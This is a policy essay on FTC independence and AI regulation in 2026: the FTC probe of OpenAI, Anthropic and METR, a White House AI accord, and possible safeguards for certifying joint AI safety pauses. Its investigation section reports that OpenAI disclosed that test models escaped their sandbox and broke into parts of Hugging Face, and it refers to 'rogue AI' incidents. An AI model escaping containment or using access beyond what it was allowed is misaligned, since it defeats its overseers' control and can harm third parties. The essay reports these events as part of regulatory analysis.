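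Godoy's list of consumer protection actions during Mufarrige's time in charge includes suits against Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception, and an inquiry into personalized pricing that covers Walmart and Uber. Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reports that Meador used a September 2026 speech to set out an ambitious plan for the FTC's rarely used power to act against unfair competition under its own statute. Officials who expected only to carry out White House orders would have little reason to develop their own theory of the agency's powers.

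Decisions that the commission took against the President's known wishes are harder to find. The Meta trial comes closest. Trump could have stopped it but did not, perhaps because he respected the agency's judgment or because he wanted the trial. He was not fond of the company, and his first administration had brought the case. A refusal by the commissioners to meet a public demand from the President would be better evidence of independence, but there has been no clear example since March 2025.

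### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks in their products. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents began. The day before, leaders of several of these companies had signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves.

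The FTC's investigation was not a reaction to the accord. It began before July 21, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). On that day, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC had therefore been investigating for at least ten weeks when the New York Post broke the story. Someone may have chosen when to tell the newspaper, but the timing alone does not show that the White House directed the investigation.

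*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes an inquiry into the leading labs and "a prominent safety watchdog". The watchdog is reportedly METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The FTC has not publicly explained what it wants from METR. The agency's consumer protection powers generally reach only organizations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so METR may be a witness rather than a suspect. It has tested models for the companies under investigation and presumably has records of what it found. Still, a certifier would need outside testers to do the kind of work METR does. If testers expect a subpoena whenever a model they examined causes trouble, some may write more cautious reports, or fewer.

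The FTC sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's source said that outside AI organizations would receive demands later. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

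The legal basis is the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them, so a company could be liable if it advertised a model as safe when its own tests showed otherwise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Both theories would be hard to apply to a model that escaped during testing, before anyone could buy it, although the companies' claims about their safeguards would be easier to challenge.

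On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but named none. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Curi thinks the administration's focus on the company appears to support this warning.

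The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI the same document demand on the same day, though Anthropic has some reason to feel singled out. The Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw its best models in June, and a week before the subpoenas a presidential task force responded to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems by ordering the whole industry to report and fix incidents at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, but the gift evidently did not stop the FTC from subpoenaing the company. Both companies had also had incidents, and Walker notes that in September they were helping to investigate tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Other authorities had begun to act too. Florida's attorney general had asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys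 general sued the company on the day the subpoenas went out.

The FTC had also investigated OpenAI when it had a Democratic majority and its members were fully protected from removal. In July 2023, under Lina Khan, it used the same legal power as in the 2026 investigation to send the company a 20-page demand about its handling of personal data and its chatbot's false statements about people. Almost any commission would probably have opened an investigation in 2026, after far more serious incidents.

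### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. In December the White House announced that the companies are to hire the auditors by December 31, and it set dates in January for control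 standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

None of the reported terms grants an antitrust exemption or limits how fast anyone may train a model. Trump said the same day that the government would not restrict AI development. Each company would check its own models and hire its own auditor, which carries little antitrust risk. The risk would be greater if the six companies wrote control standards together.

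Trump's signature would not protect the companies if they went further. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant any. Six companies that agreed at a White House lunch to slow down together would be in the same position.

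The President's description of the accord may hurt the companies that joined it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other". The accord as reported has each company policing itself, but competitors that police each other sound much more like a cartel, and the consumers suing over the alleged AI slowdown built their complaint from public remarks. On the same day, Sam Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A company is allowed to decide that by itself, and OpenAI had just halted a release after poor safety tests, but a plaintiff would present his remark alongside the President's.

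Ferguson has since taken a role in the White House's own AI policy. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Ferguson among its members. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and Ferguson lead it together. The group has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it cannot clear an agreement or compel testimony. Three weeks later, Ferguson's commission used its own power to compel testimony.

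The FTC has been part of a presidential task force before. In 2024 President Biden announced a "strike force" on unfair prices, led jointly by the FTC and the Justice Department, while Khan was still protected from removal as a commissioner. But that group dealt with prices across the economy, whereas a handful of companies dominate frontier AI. When the AI task force, which answers to the President, discusses an incident at Anthropic, it is discussing a company that Ferguson's agency is investigating. This overlap is better evidence of a weak boundary between the White House and the FTC than the date on which a newspaper learned of the investigation.

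### When the certifier is investigating the applicants

The rule against advisory opinions on conduct under investigation probably would not stop an application for certification. The practical difficulty is that the same evidence would matter to both the AI investigation and the clearance.

To justify a 90-day pause, three companies would have to show the FTC that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They would hand over failed tests, internal warnings and perhaps a list of earlier models with the same weakness. The agency's consumer protection lawyers want these documents, and could compare them with what the companies told customers. Unless Congress restricted how the FTC could use an application, the companies' best evidence for a clearance would also be the strongest support for a deception case against them. A company's lawyers might well advise it to say less, or not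 to apply.

The commissioners could also use each matter as leverage in the other. They could delay the clearance until Anthropic settled the investigation, or drop the investigation if the company accepted a condition on its clearance. Consumer protection settlements with the FTC commonly last 20 years. A company facing an urgent danger might accept terms it would otherwise fight in court, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether the outcome was due to the danger or the pressure. If the Senate confirms Mufarrige, the official who ran the investigation will have one of the three votes on a clearance.

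Many regulators work with this kind of conflict. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the filings of companies that want to sell shares while its enforcement lawyers investigate some of the same companies. The FTC approved TRUSTe's children's privacy program and later charged the company with deception. The investigation could also make the FTC a better certifier, because its staff will have read thousands of pages about how the labs test their models and what went wrong. Applicants would have more to fear from a regulator that subpoenas them, but the public would have less reason to suspect that it was licensing a cartel as a favor.

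Ferguson's attitude to the companies has been consistent so far. He distrusts their calls for an exemption, and he has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. Together, these positions mean that a lab with a dangerous model should hold it back alone, at its own expense, without asking its competitors to stop too. That policy is defensible, but it suggests that the FTC would be inclined to reject an application for a joint pause, whatever the White House wanted.

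### New policy or presidential direction

Elections change what the FTC does, and did so before 2025. Republican commissioners would have dropped some Biden-era rules and taken up complaints about advertising boycotts even if two Democrats had stayed to vote against them. In the Omnicom case, the Democrats would probably have lost 3–2 or, with Meador recused, tied 2–2 and forced the majority to compromise. A single commissioner can sign an investigative demand under a resolution the commission has already approved, so the Democrats might not have stopped the demand to Media Matters, but they could have read the file and published their views on it.

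The same difficulty arises when the White House does give the FTC an instruction. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the agency to review earlier orders and set aside those that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the commission cited the plan when it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented from that order when the commission adopted it, before Trump was elected. Ferguson therefore already agreed with the instruction he was carrying out, and an observer can't tell whether his own opinion or the President's policy decided the outcome for Rytr.

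Lawyers at the firm Wiley take a similar view in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*. They expect greater presidential control to make enforcement vary more between administrations, which is a change of degree for most of the agency's work. The FTC's leaders still describe its role as distinct from the Justice Department's.

A clearance for AI companies would be different because a President might care about that particular decision. There is no proven case since March 2025 of Trump dictating a result at the FTC, but there is also little reason to think that the commission would refuse him. In April 2025, shortly before the Meta trial, The Verge asked Ferguson what he would do if the President told him to drop the case. He said that he would be very surprised if that happened, but that he thought it important to obey lawful orders. After Trump v. Slaughter,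 a presidential order to approve or refuse the three companies' pause might well be lawful unless Congress had written a procedure that forbade such orders.

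## What Congress could put in place of removal protection

Congress can no longer keep a commissioner in office against the President's wishes, but it can decide what has to happen before a clearance takes effect. A law could set how many commissioners must agree, how long they have to decide, what they must publish and who may challenge the result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. The strongest safeguards are legally riskier than ordinary procedural rules because they depend on which party the commissioners belong to.

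### A quorum drawn from both parties

The FTC sets its own quorum, which shrinks as commissioners leave. If no commissioner remains, another of its rules passes many of its powers to the general counsel. Unless a certification law overrode these rules, a staff lawyer might approve an industry-wide slowdown.

In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) examined 76 federal commissions and found that Congress had written a quorum requirement into the statutes of 41. For 28 of these, the quorum is a fixed number of members, so vacancies can shut the commission down. They suggest that Congress could add a condition that a commission has a quorum only if its current members include people from at least two parties. They would count members in office rather than members at the meeting, so that the minority could not block a vote by staying away.

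Under such a rule, three commissioners from the President's party could still clear the three companies' 90-day pause over a Democrat's objection. But the Democrat would have seen the failed tests and could publish a dissent. Congress would also have to guarantee every commissioner access to the file and the staff. When a court briefly returned Slaughter to the FTC in September 2025, officials told her that staff could no longer communicate directly with any commissioner except the chairman.

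Phillips argues in The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* that a two-party quorum would survive Trump v. Slaughter because it protects nobody's job. The President could dismiss anyone, but the agency would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, is less confident. In Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*, he suggests that a President could attack any fixed quorum as an undue limit on his duty to see that the laws are executed. That objection seems weak against a plain quorum of three out of five, which is common, but a quorum that depends on party is easier to attack.

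A quorum rule discourages dismissals only if the President needs the agency to act. Levin (2026), in *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC*, doubted that Trump would dismiss the last Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) without a replacement ready. The FCC needs three members to act, and its Republican chairman wanted to change the rules on broadcast ownership. A President who dislikes AI exemptions would lose nothing by disabling the agency that grants them. Congress could strengthen the deterrent by applying the two-party quorum to everything the FTC does, so that dismissing the last Democrat would also stop its merger cases. If a President dismissed that member anyway, the rule could do a lot of damage. The National Labor Relations Board went nearly a year without being able to decide cases after Trump dismissed one of its members in early 2025.

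The quorum requirement causes no delay while the seats are filled, but it blocks all certification when they are not. Congress lets two members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission act for six months after the third leaves. The same rule at the FTC would let it respond to an emergency, but would also give a President six months in which two loyal commissioners could approve whatever he wanted.

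### Four votes out of five

A supermajority rule would let minority commissioners block an action as well as argue against it. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the President's party holds a bare majority of the seats, such a rule requires the consent of at least one minority commissioner.

Suppose Congress gives certification to a five-seat commission with the FTC's limit of three members from one party, and requires four votes to certify. The President wants the three companies' pause certified, perhaps because they have donated to his causes. The three commissioners from his party vote for it, but they need one more vote. One of the other two may well agree if the evidence is good, but both can refuse and publish their reasons if it is poor. The President can dismiss them, but he would still have only three votes, so the commission could not certify anything.

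The same rule lets a President who wants no agreements block them all. He can dismiss the two minority members and nominate no one, without persuading a commissioner or giving a reason. That would prevent every certification for the rest of his term, however dangerous the model or sound the agreement. With the FTC's membership in early December 2026, he would not need to dismiss anyone.

The Federal Election Commission already has a similar design. It has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and it needs four votes to enforce the law or issue an advisory opinion. Its opinions are closer to certification than the FTC's, because people who rely on them in good faith are safe from penalties under the election laws. According to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, the commission had routinely deadlocked in major cases, and by mid-2026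 it had no quorum and could neither enforce the law nor issue opinions.

Congress dealt with vacancies differently at the Federal Reserve. Some decisions of its seven-member board require five votes, but if fewer than five governors are in office, a unanimous vote of those who remain is enough. If Congress copied that clause for AI agreements, a President could dismiss the two minority members and have the other three approve an agreement unanimously. If the law instead required a fixed number of votes, dismissals could leave too few members to approve one. The fixed number is better if wrongful approvals do more harm than wrongful refusals, but that is far from obvious when the danger is a biological weapon.

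As a compromise, Congress could fall back on the notice model. If the commission had fewer than four members for 30 days, the companies could file a notice and go ahead, with only the defense the 2026 bills would give them. The President could no longer block every agreement by emptying seats. He could still empty them to help an agreement the commission would have rejected, but the companies would then have to defend it in court.

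Congress would also need to decide how many votes it takes to revoke a clearance. If three commissioners can revoke a clearance that four approved, a new majority can threaten the companies with revocation on day 40 of their pause. If revocation also takes four votes, a President who dismisses the minority members leaves the commission with too few votes to revoke or certify.

A supermajority rule would probably survive a legal challenge, because Congress can provide that a clearance doesn't exist until four commissioners have agreed to it. The President might argue that the rule gives an opponent control over executive power, but he could dismiss that opponent at any time. Winning the fourth vote would slow decisions, perhaps by a few days for a clear danger and by much longer for a doubtful one.

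### Whether the party limit is constitutional

The two-party quorum and the four-vote rule depend on the partisan-balance rule. Without it, a President could fill all five seats with his own supporters and easily get four votes.

Bernard Sharfman and Nick Morgan argue in Notice & Comment that the Supreme Court would support a President who ignored the same limit at the Securities and Exchange Commission. They rely on the Court's broad reading of the clause that gives executive power to the President. A reply in Notice & Comment accuses them of confusing the power to remove officials with the power to appoint them.

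The reply is the stronger argument. On the Court's reading, the Constitution gives the President sole control of removal but makes him share appointments with the Senate. Even in Myers v. United States, the Court accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office, as long as they do not narrow the field so far that Congress in effect chooses the officer. A rule that excludes members of one party from two of five seats leaves the President millions of people to choose from. Still, the question is open. Under the first President Bush, the Justice Department's legal advisers thought that such limits violated the Appointments Clause, which they read as making the Senate's consent the only check on the President's choice of senior officers. The department revised its position under President Clinton.

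Party limits also face a First Amendment challenge because the government is choosing officials partly by their political associations. Hardy (2023) notes that the Supreme Court avoided this question in Carney v. Adams, a case about Delaware's judges, by ruling that the plaintiff lacked standing. Justia's *Libertarian Party of Ohio v. Wilhem* (2021) summarizes a federal appeals ruling that upheld party balance on Ohio's elections commission because the state could treat party as an appropriate qualification for that job. A court might find party less relevant to judging the safety of an AI model.

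The rule has a loophole even if the courts uphold it. Kelliher points out that it applies only at nomination, so a lifelong Republican could become an independent the night before and take one of the other two seats. Feinstein and Hemel found that recent Presidents had appointed genuine opponents to the other party's seats, but those Presidents did not need an opponent's vote, whereas this President would under a four-vote rule.

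Levin makes a bolder argument about the FCC, that its party limit shows Congress always intended both parties to have members. He expects litigation over whether a one-party commission's rulings have the force of law, but he does not predict that the challengers would win. The possibility alone would worry companies that held a clearance from a one-party FTC, because a customer suing over the pause could argue that the clearance had no legal force.

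Congress could provide that the FTC's power to certify will end if a court strikes down the party limit. Clearances already granted could remain valid until they expire.

### Deadlines and published reasons

If Congress sets a deadline for the commission, it also has to say what happens when the commission misses it. In merger review, the companies may close their deal if the commission has not acted by the end of the waiting period. The same rule for AI agreements would let a President get around the four-vote rule by telling his commissioners to do nothing. If inaction counted as a refusal, he could block an agreement the same way.

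Federal energy law offers a partial solution. A proposed electricity rate generally takes effect if the energy commission does not act within 60 days. In 2021, a new trading system for utilities in the Southeast took effect this way because the commissioners had split 2–2. Under a 2018 law, opponents can challenge such a result as if the commission had issued an order, and each commissioner must explain his or her position in writing. An AI law could treat the FTC's failure to act within 30 days as a refusal, require the same written explanations, and allow an immediate court challenge.

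Deadlines are legally safe, since Congress often imposes them on departments whose heads the President can dismiss. They save time, but a short deadline may lead cautious commissioners to refuse to certify an agreement because they haven't finished reading the evidence.

Congress could just as safely require the commission to publish its reasons. Courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the Commerce Secretary's stated reason contrived. The Secretary served at the President's pleasure, so this kind of review does not depend on removal protection. For the 90-day pause, the commission would have to explain what the test showed, why a shorter pause would not be enough, and what customers stand to lose. It should also list any contacts with the White House about the case.

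The commission would have to put details of how a model helps to make a pathogen in a secret annex, which outsiders could not check. Writing a careful decision takes perhaps a week or two, so in an emergency the commission could issue a short order at once and the full explanation within 30 days.

### Review by a court, or approval by one

Judicial review of an approval does not delay the start of an agreement if the approval stays in force while the case proceeds. But the Constitution requires a plaintiff with a concrete injury. A subscriber who pays for a model that has stopped improving probably has one, while a citizen who merely distrusts the companies does not.

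Kelliher expects the courts to reverse formerly independent commissions more often now. He says the Environmental Protection Agency, whose head the President could always dismiss, has lost in court much more often than the energy commission, and he attributes this to political decision-making at the agency. The two agencies also decide different kinds of cases, so the comparison is rough. But judges would hesitate to second-guess a prediction about a dangerous model, and an appeal commonly takes about a year. A 90-day pause would be over by then, so the ruling would mainly affect later pauses.

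Congress could instead require a court to approve each agreement. Under a similar law, the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department can settle a civil antitrust suit only if a judge finds the settlement in the public interest. Ordinary federal judges have life tenure, so no President could dismiss them over a ruling. But they can decide only real disputes, and three companies asking for permission unopposed do not obviously have one. The Justice Department could create a dispute by suing the companies and settling on terms that allow the pause, although an official the President can dismiss would then decide whether to sue. The Tunney Act also requires at least 60 days for public comment, which is two-thirds of the length of the pause.

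A specialized court like the Tax Court could hear applications without these limits. The Supreme Court has not decided whether judges on such a court can keep removal protection. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) raises the question of whether these courts are now also under full presidential control.

Britain once used a court for this purpose. From 1956 its Restrictive Practices Court, made up of judges and lay members, decided whether agreements between competitors served the public interest. The law listed the acceptable justifications, including that a restriction was reasonably necessary to protect the public against injury from the goods. In 1958 an association of chemists used that justification to defend a rule that kept medicines out of ordinary shops. The court found the restriction unnecessary and struck it down.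 So a court can judge a safety defense when the legislature tells it to, but it needs evidence from both sides, and hearing that evidence usually takes months.

### A second signature from the Justice Department

Congress could require the Attorney General to agree to each clearance, as it did for exporters' certificates. Because the President can now dismiss the leaders of both the FTC and the Justice Department, this requirement would add little protection against a clearance he wants. It would also give him another way to block clearances.

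Joint sign-off still has practical advantages. It would bind the only agency that can bring criminal antitrust charges, and a second group of career lawyers might notice mistakes. It is also the safeguard least vulnerable to constitutional challenge. The delay can be short if both agencies review the application at the same time, but it could double if one waits for the other to finish. Congress should not let either agency revoke the clearance alone, because the companies would then have to keep both satisfied throughout the pause.

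### Expiry dates and private lawsuits

An expiry date limits the harm from a bad approval because the approval ends without anyone having to act. The clearance for the 90-day pause could lapse on day 90, with one renewal allowed if the companies produce new evidence. If Congress also made the clearance irrevocable until then, except for fraud or a breach of its terms, the threat of revocation would largely disappear. But the commissioners would regain their leverage when the companies applied to renew, and if the renewal came late, the pause would end whether or not the model was safe.

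Congress could also give the law itself an expiry date. That would address Justice Gorsuch's worry about powers Congress cannot take back, since a President cannot veto an expiry date already in the law. But Congress often renews laws late. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, from which both AI bills borrow definitions, lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 during a government shutdown. A similar lapse in the middle of a pause would expose the companies to suits over everything they did next, unless the law protected agreements already in force.

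Keeping some private lawsuits available would let customers challenge a favor that no official wants to examine. Exporters' certificates offer a good compromise. Plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, the court presumes that certified conduct was lawful, and a plaintiff who loses pays the defendant's legal costs. Congress can clearly allow such suits, and they do not delay a clearance, but they do make a clearance less attractive to companies. In the earlier illustration of ten million subscribers, limiting damages to actual losses would reduce the companies' exposure from $90 million to $30 million. That may be tolerable, but a general counsel would still prefer to have no exposure.

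| Safeguard | Unjustified approval | Unjustified refusal | Threat of revocation | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party quorum | Exposes it | Makes it easier, through vacancies | Exposes it | None with enough seats filled; otherwise a complete stop |
| Four votes out of five | Prevents most | Makes it easier | Reduces it, if revocation also takes four | Days or weeks |
| Fixed deadline | No help | Helps against delay only | No help | Saves time |
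| Published reasons | Helps | Helps, if the commission decides at all | Helps | A week or two |
| Judicial review | Helps, if an injured person sues | Helps a little, usually too late | Helps, if the clearance stays in force meanwhile | None for approvals; about a year to overturn a refusal |
| Approval by a court | Helps a great deal | Helps | Helps, if only the court can revoke | Months |
| Justice Department signature | Helps a little | Makes it easier | Makes it worse, if either agency can revoke | Small, if the reviews run together |
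| Expiry date | Limits the harm | No help | Helps, if the clearance is otherwise irrevocable | Time to renew |
| Private lawsuits | Help | No help | No help | None |

### Why refusals are the hardest to correct

To approve an agreement, a certifier has to hold a vote and issue an order, which a plaintiff can then challenge. But it can refuse an agreement by doing nothing. If the President has left the commission without enough members, there may be no decision to appeal and nobody a court could order to make one. Bednar and Phillips note that courts have indicated they cannot compel a President to fill vacancies.

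The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022. A federal appeals court would not let employees take their cases straight to court, calling the lack of a quorum a "temporary circumstance". In 2025 another appeals court was more sympathetic to employees who had no functioning body to hear their appeals. Bednar and Phillips want Congress to make the decisions of an agency's in-house judges final when the commission above them loses its quorum. An FTC examiner's recommendation on an AI agreement could then take effect without a commission vote. That would be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on patent judges, which held that lower-ranking officials may not make final decisions for the executive branch without review by a superior.

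Even when a commission refuses to certify an agreement, winning an appeal may not help. A court that finds the commission's reasons inadequate rarely orders it to approve the agreement. The court normally sends the case back, and the commission may refuse again for better reasons. The companies might not appeal at all, because they need other things from the same administration. The people with the most to lose from a wrongful refusal are those whom the dangerous model might harm, but they don't know who they are, and a court would probably consider their injury too speculative for a lawsuit.

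The best remedy is probably to make the commission's refusal less final. Under the fallback to the notice model, companies would keep a defense they could use without the commission's approval. Congress could extend that defense to formal refusals as well, but then the commission could do little to stop a bad agreement except advise a court against it.

### What the new Senate can do

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities for January 2027 at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. A simple majority of senators can confirm or reject a nominee, so from January no one can join the FTC without some Democratic support. The President cannot easily bypass the Senate, because the law that lets him appoint acting heads of departments does not apply to commissions like the FTC.

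Democrats have had no such power during Trump's second term. When a reporter asked in March 2025 whether he would appoint Democrats to these bodies, his press secretary answered "No" (The Washington Times, 2025). The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* reports 12 Republicans and no Democrats among newly confirmed members, and nine boards and commissions, including the FTC, with no opposition members.

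Kelliher thinks a Senate controlled by the opposition could refuse to confirm the President's nominees unless he also nominated people it chose. If the outgoing Senate confirms Chris Mufarrige to the FTC before January, Trump will have no other Republican nominee there to pair with a Democrat. Otherwise, Democrats can demand that Trump nominate a Democrat alongside him. But the FTC can operate with its two current members, and Trump could dismiss the new Democrat the day after the Senate confirmed both nominees. Democrats would therefore need to withhold something else he wanted, such as the confirmation of nominees to other agencies.

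Open Markets Institute's *Congress Fails to Fight as Trump Destroys Independence of Regulatory Agencies* argues that senators' only remaining check is to withhold confirmation and, where the law permits, deny an agency its quorum. The law doesn't let them deny the FTC a quorum. A statutory quorum would change that, and a four-vote rule would strengthen the check further, since the Senate could then refuse to confirm nominal independents who were really the President's allies. It would also let the Senate block every AI agreement.

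Slaughter also warns that if a Democrat becomes President in January 2029 and the FTC has only Republican members, the new President may have to choose between a Republican chairman and an empty commission. If the commission were empty, AI companies whose clearance was due for renewal that month might be unable to renew it.

### The likelihood of a veto

Trump would probably veto a bill that required a Democratic vote for an FTC decision. He won the right to dismiss the agency's Democrats and is unlikely to give up the benefit. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. On current counts, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. They would first need four Republican senators to end a filibuster.

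Phillips is more hopeful. He points out that Republicans would benefit from a two-party quorum under the next Democratic President, and that the Republican chairman of a committee overseeing the derivatives regulator has acknowledged that it is important for the regulator to have members from both parties. He thinks overriding a veto would not be difficult if the parties united behind a bill. The same is true of any bill, but no such coalition has formed around AI agreements.

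Sponsors could attach the safeguards to the annual defense bill, which is hard for a president to veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. He would also have less reason to object to deadlines, published explanations and expiry dates than to removal protection, because they leave his control of the commission intact.

Congress has more leverage over the power to certify AI agreements than over the FTC's existing powers, which Trump would keep, unchecked, if he vetoed new safeguards. No agency can yet certify an AI agreement, so vetoing a bill that contained both the safeguards and the exemption would leave him without that power. But his administration has already dismissed the companies' request as moat-digging, and he has shown no sign of wanting the exemption that Democrats would offer in return for limits on his control of the FTC.
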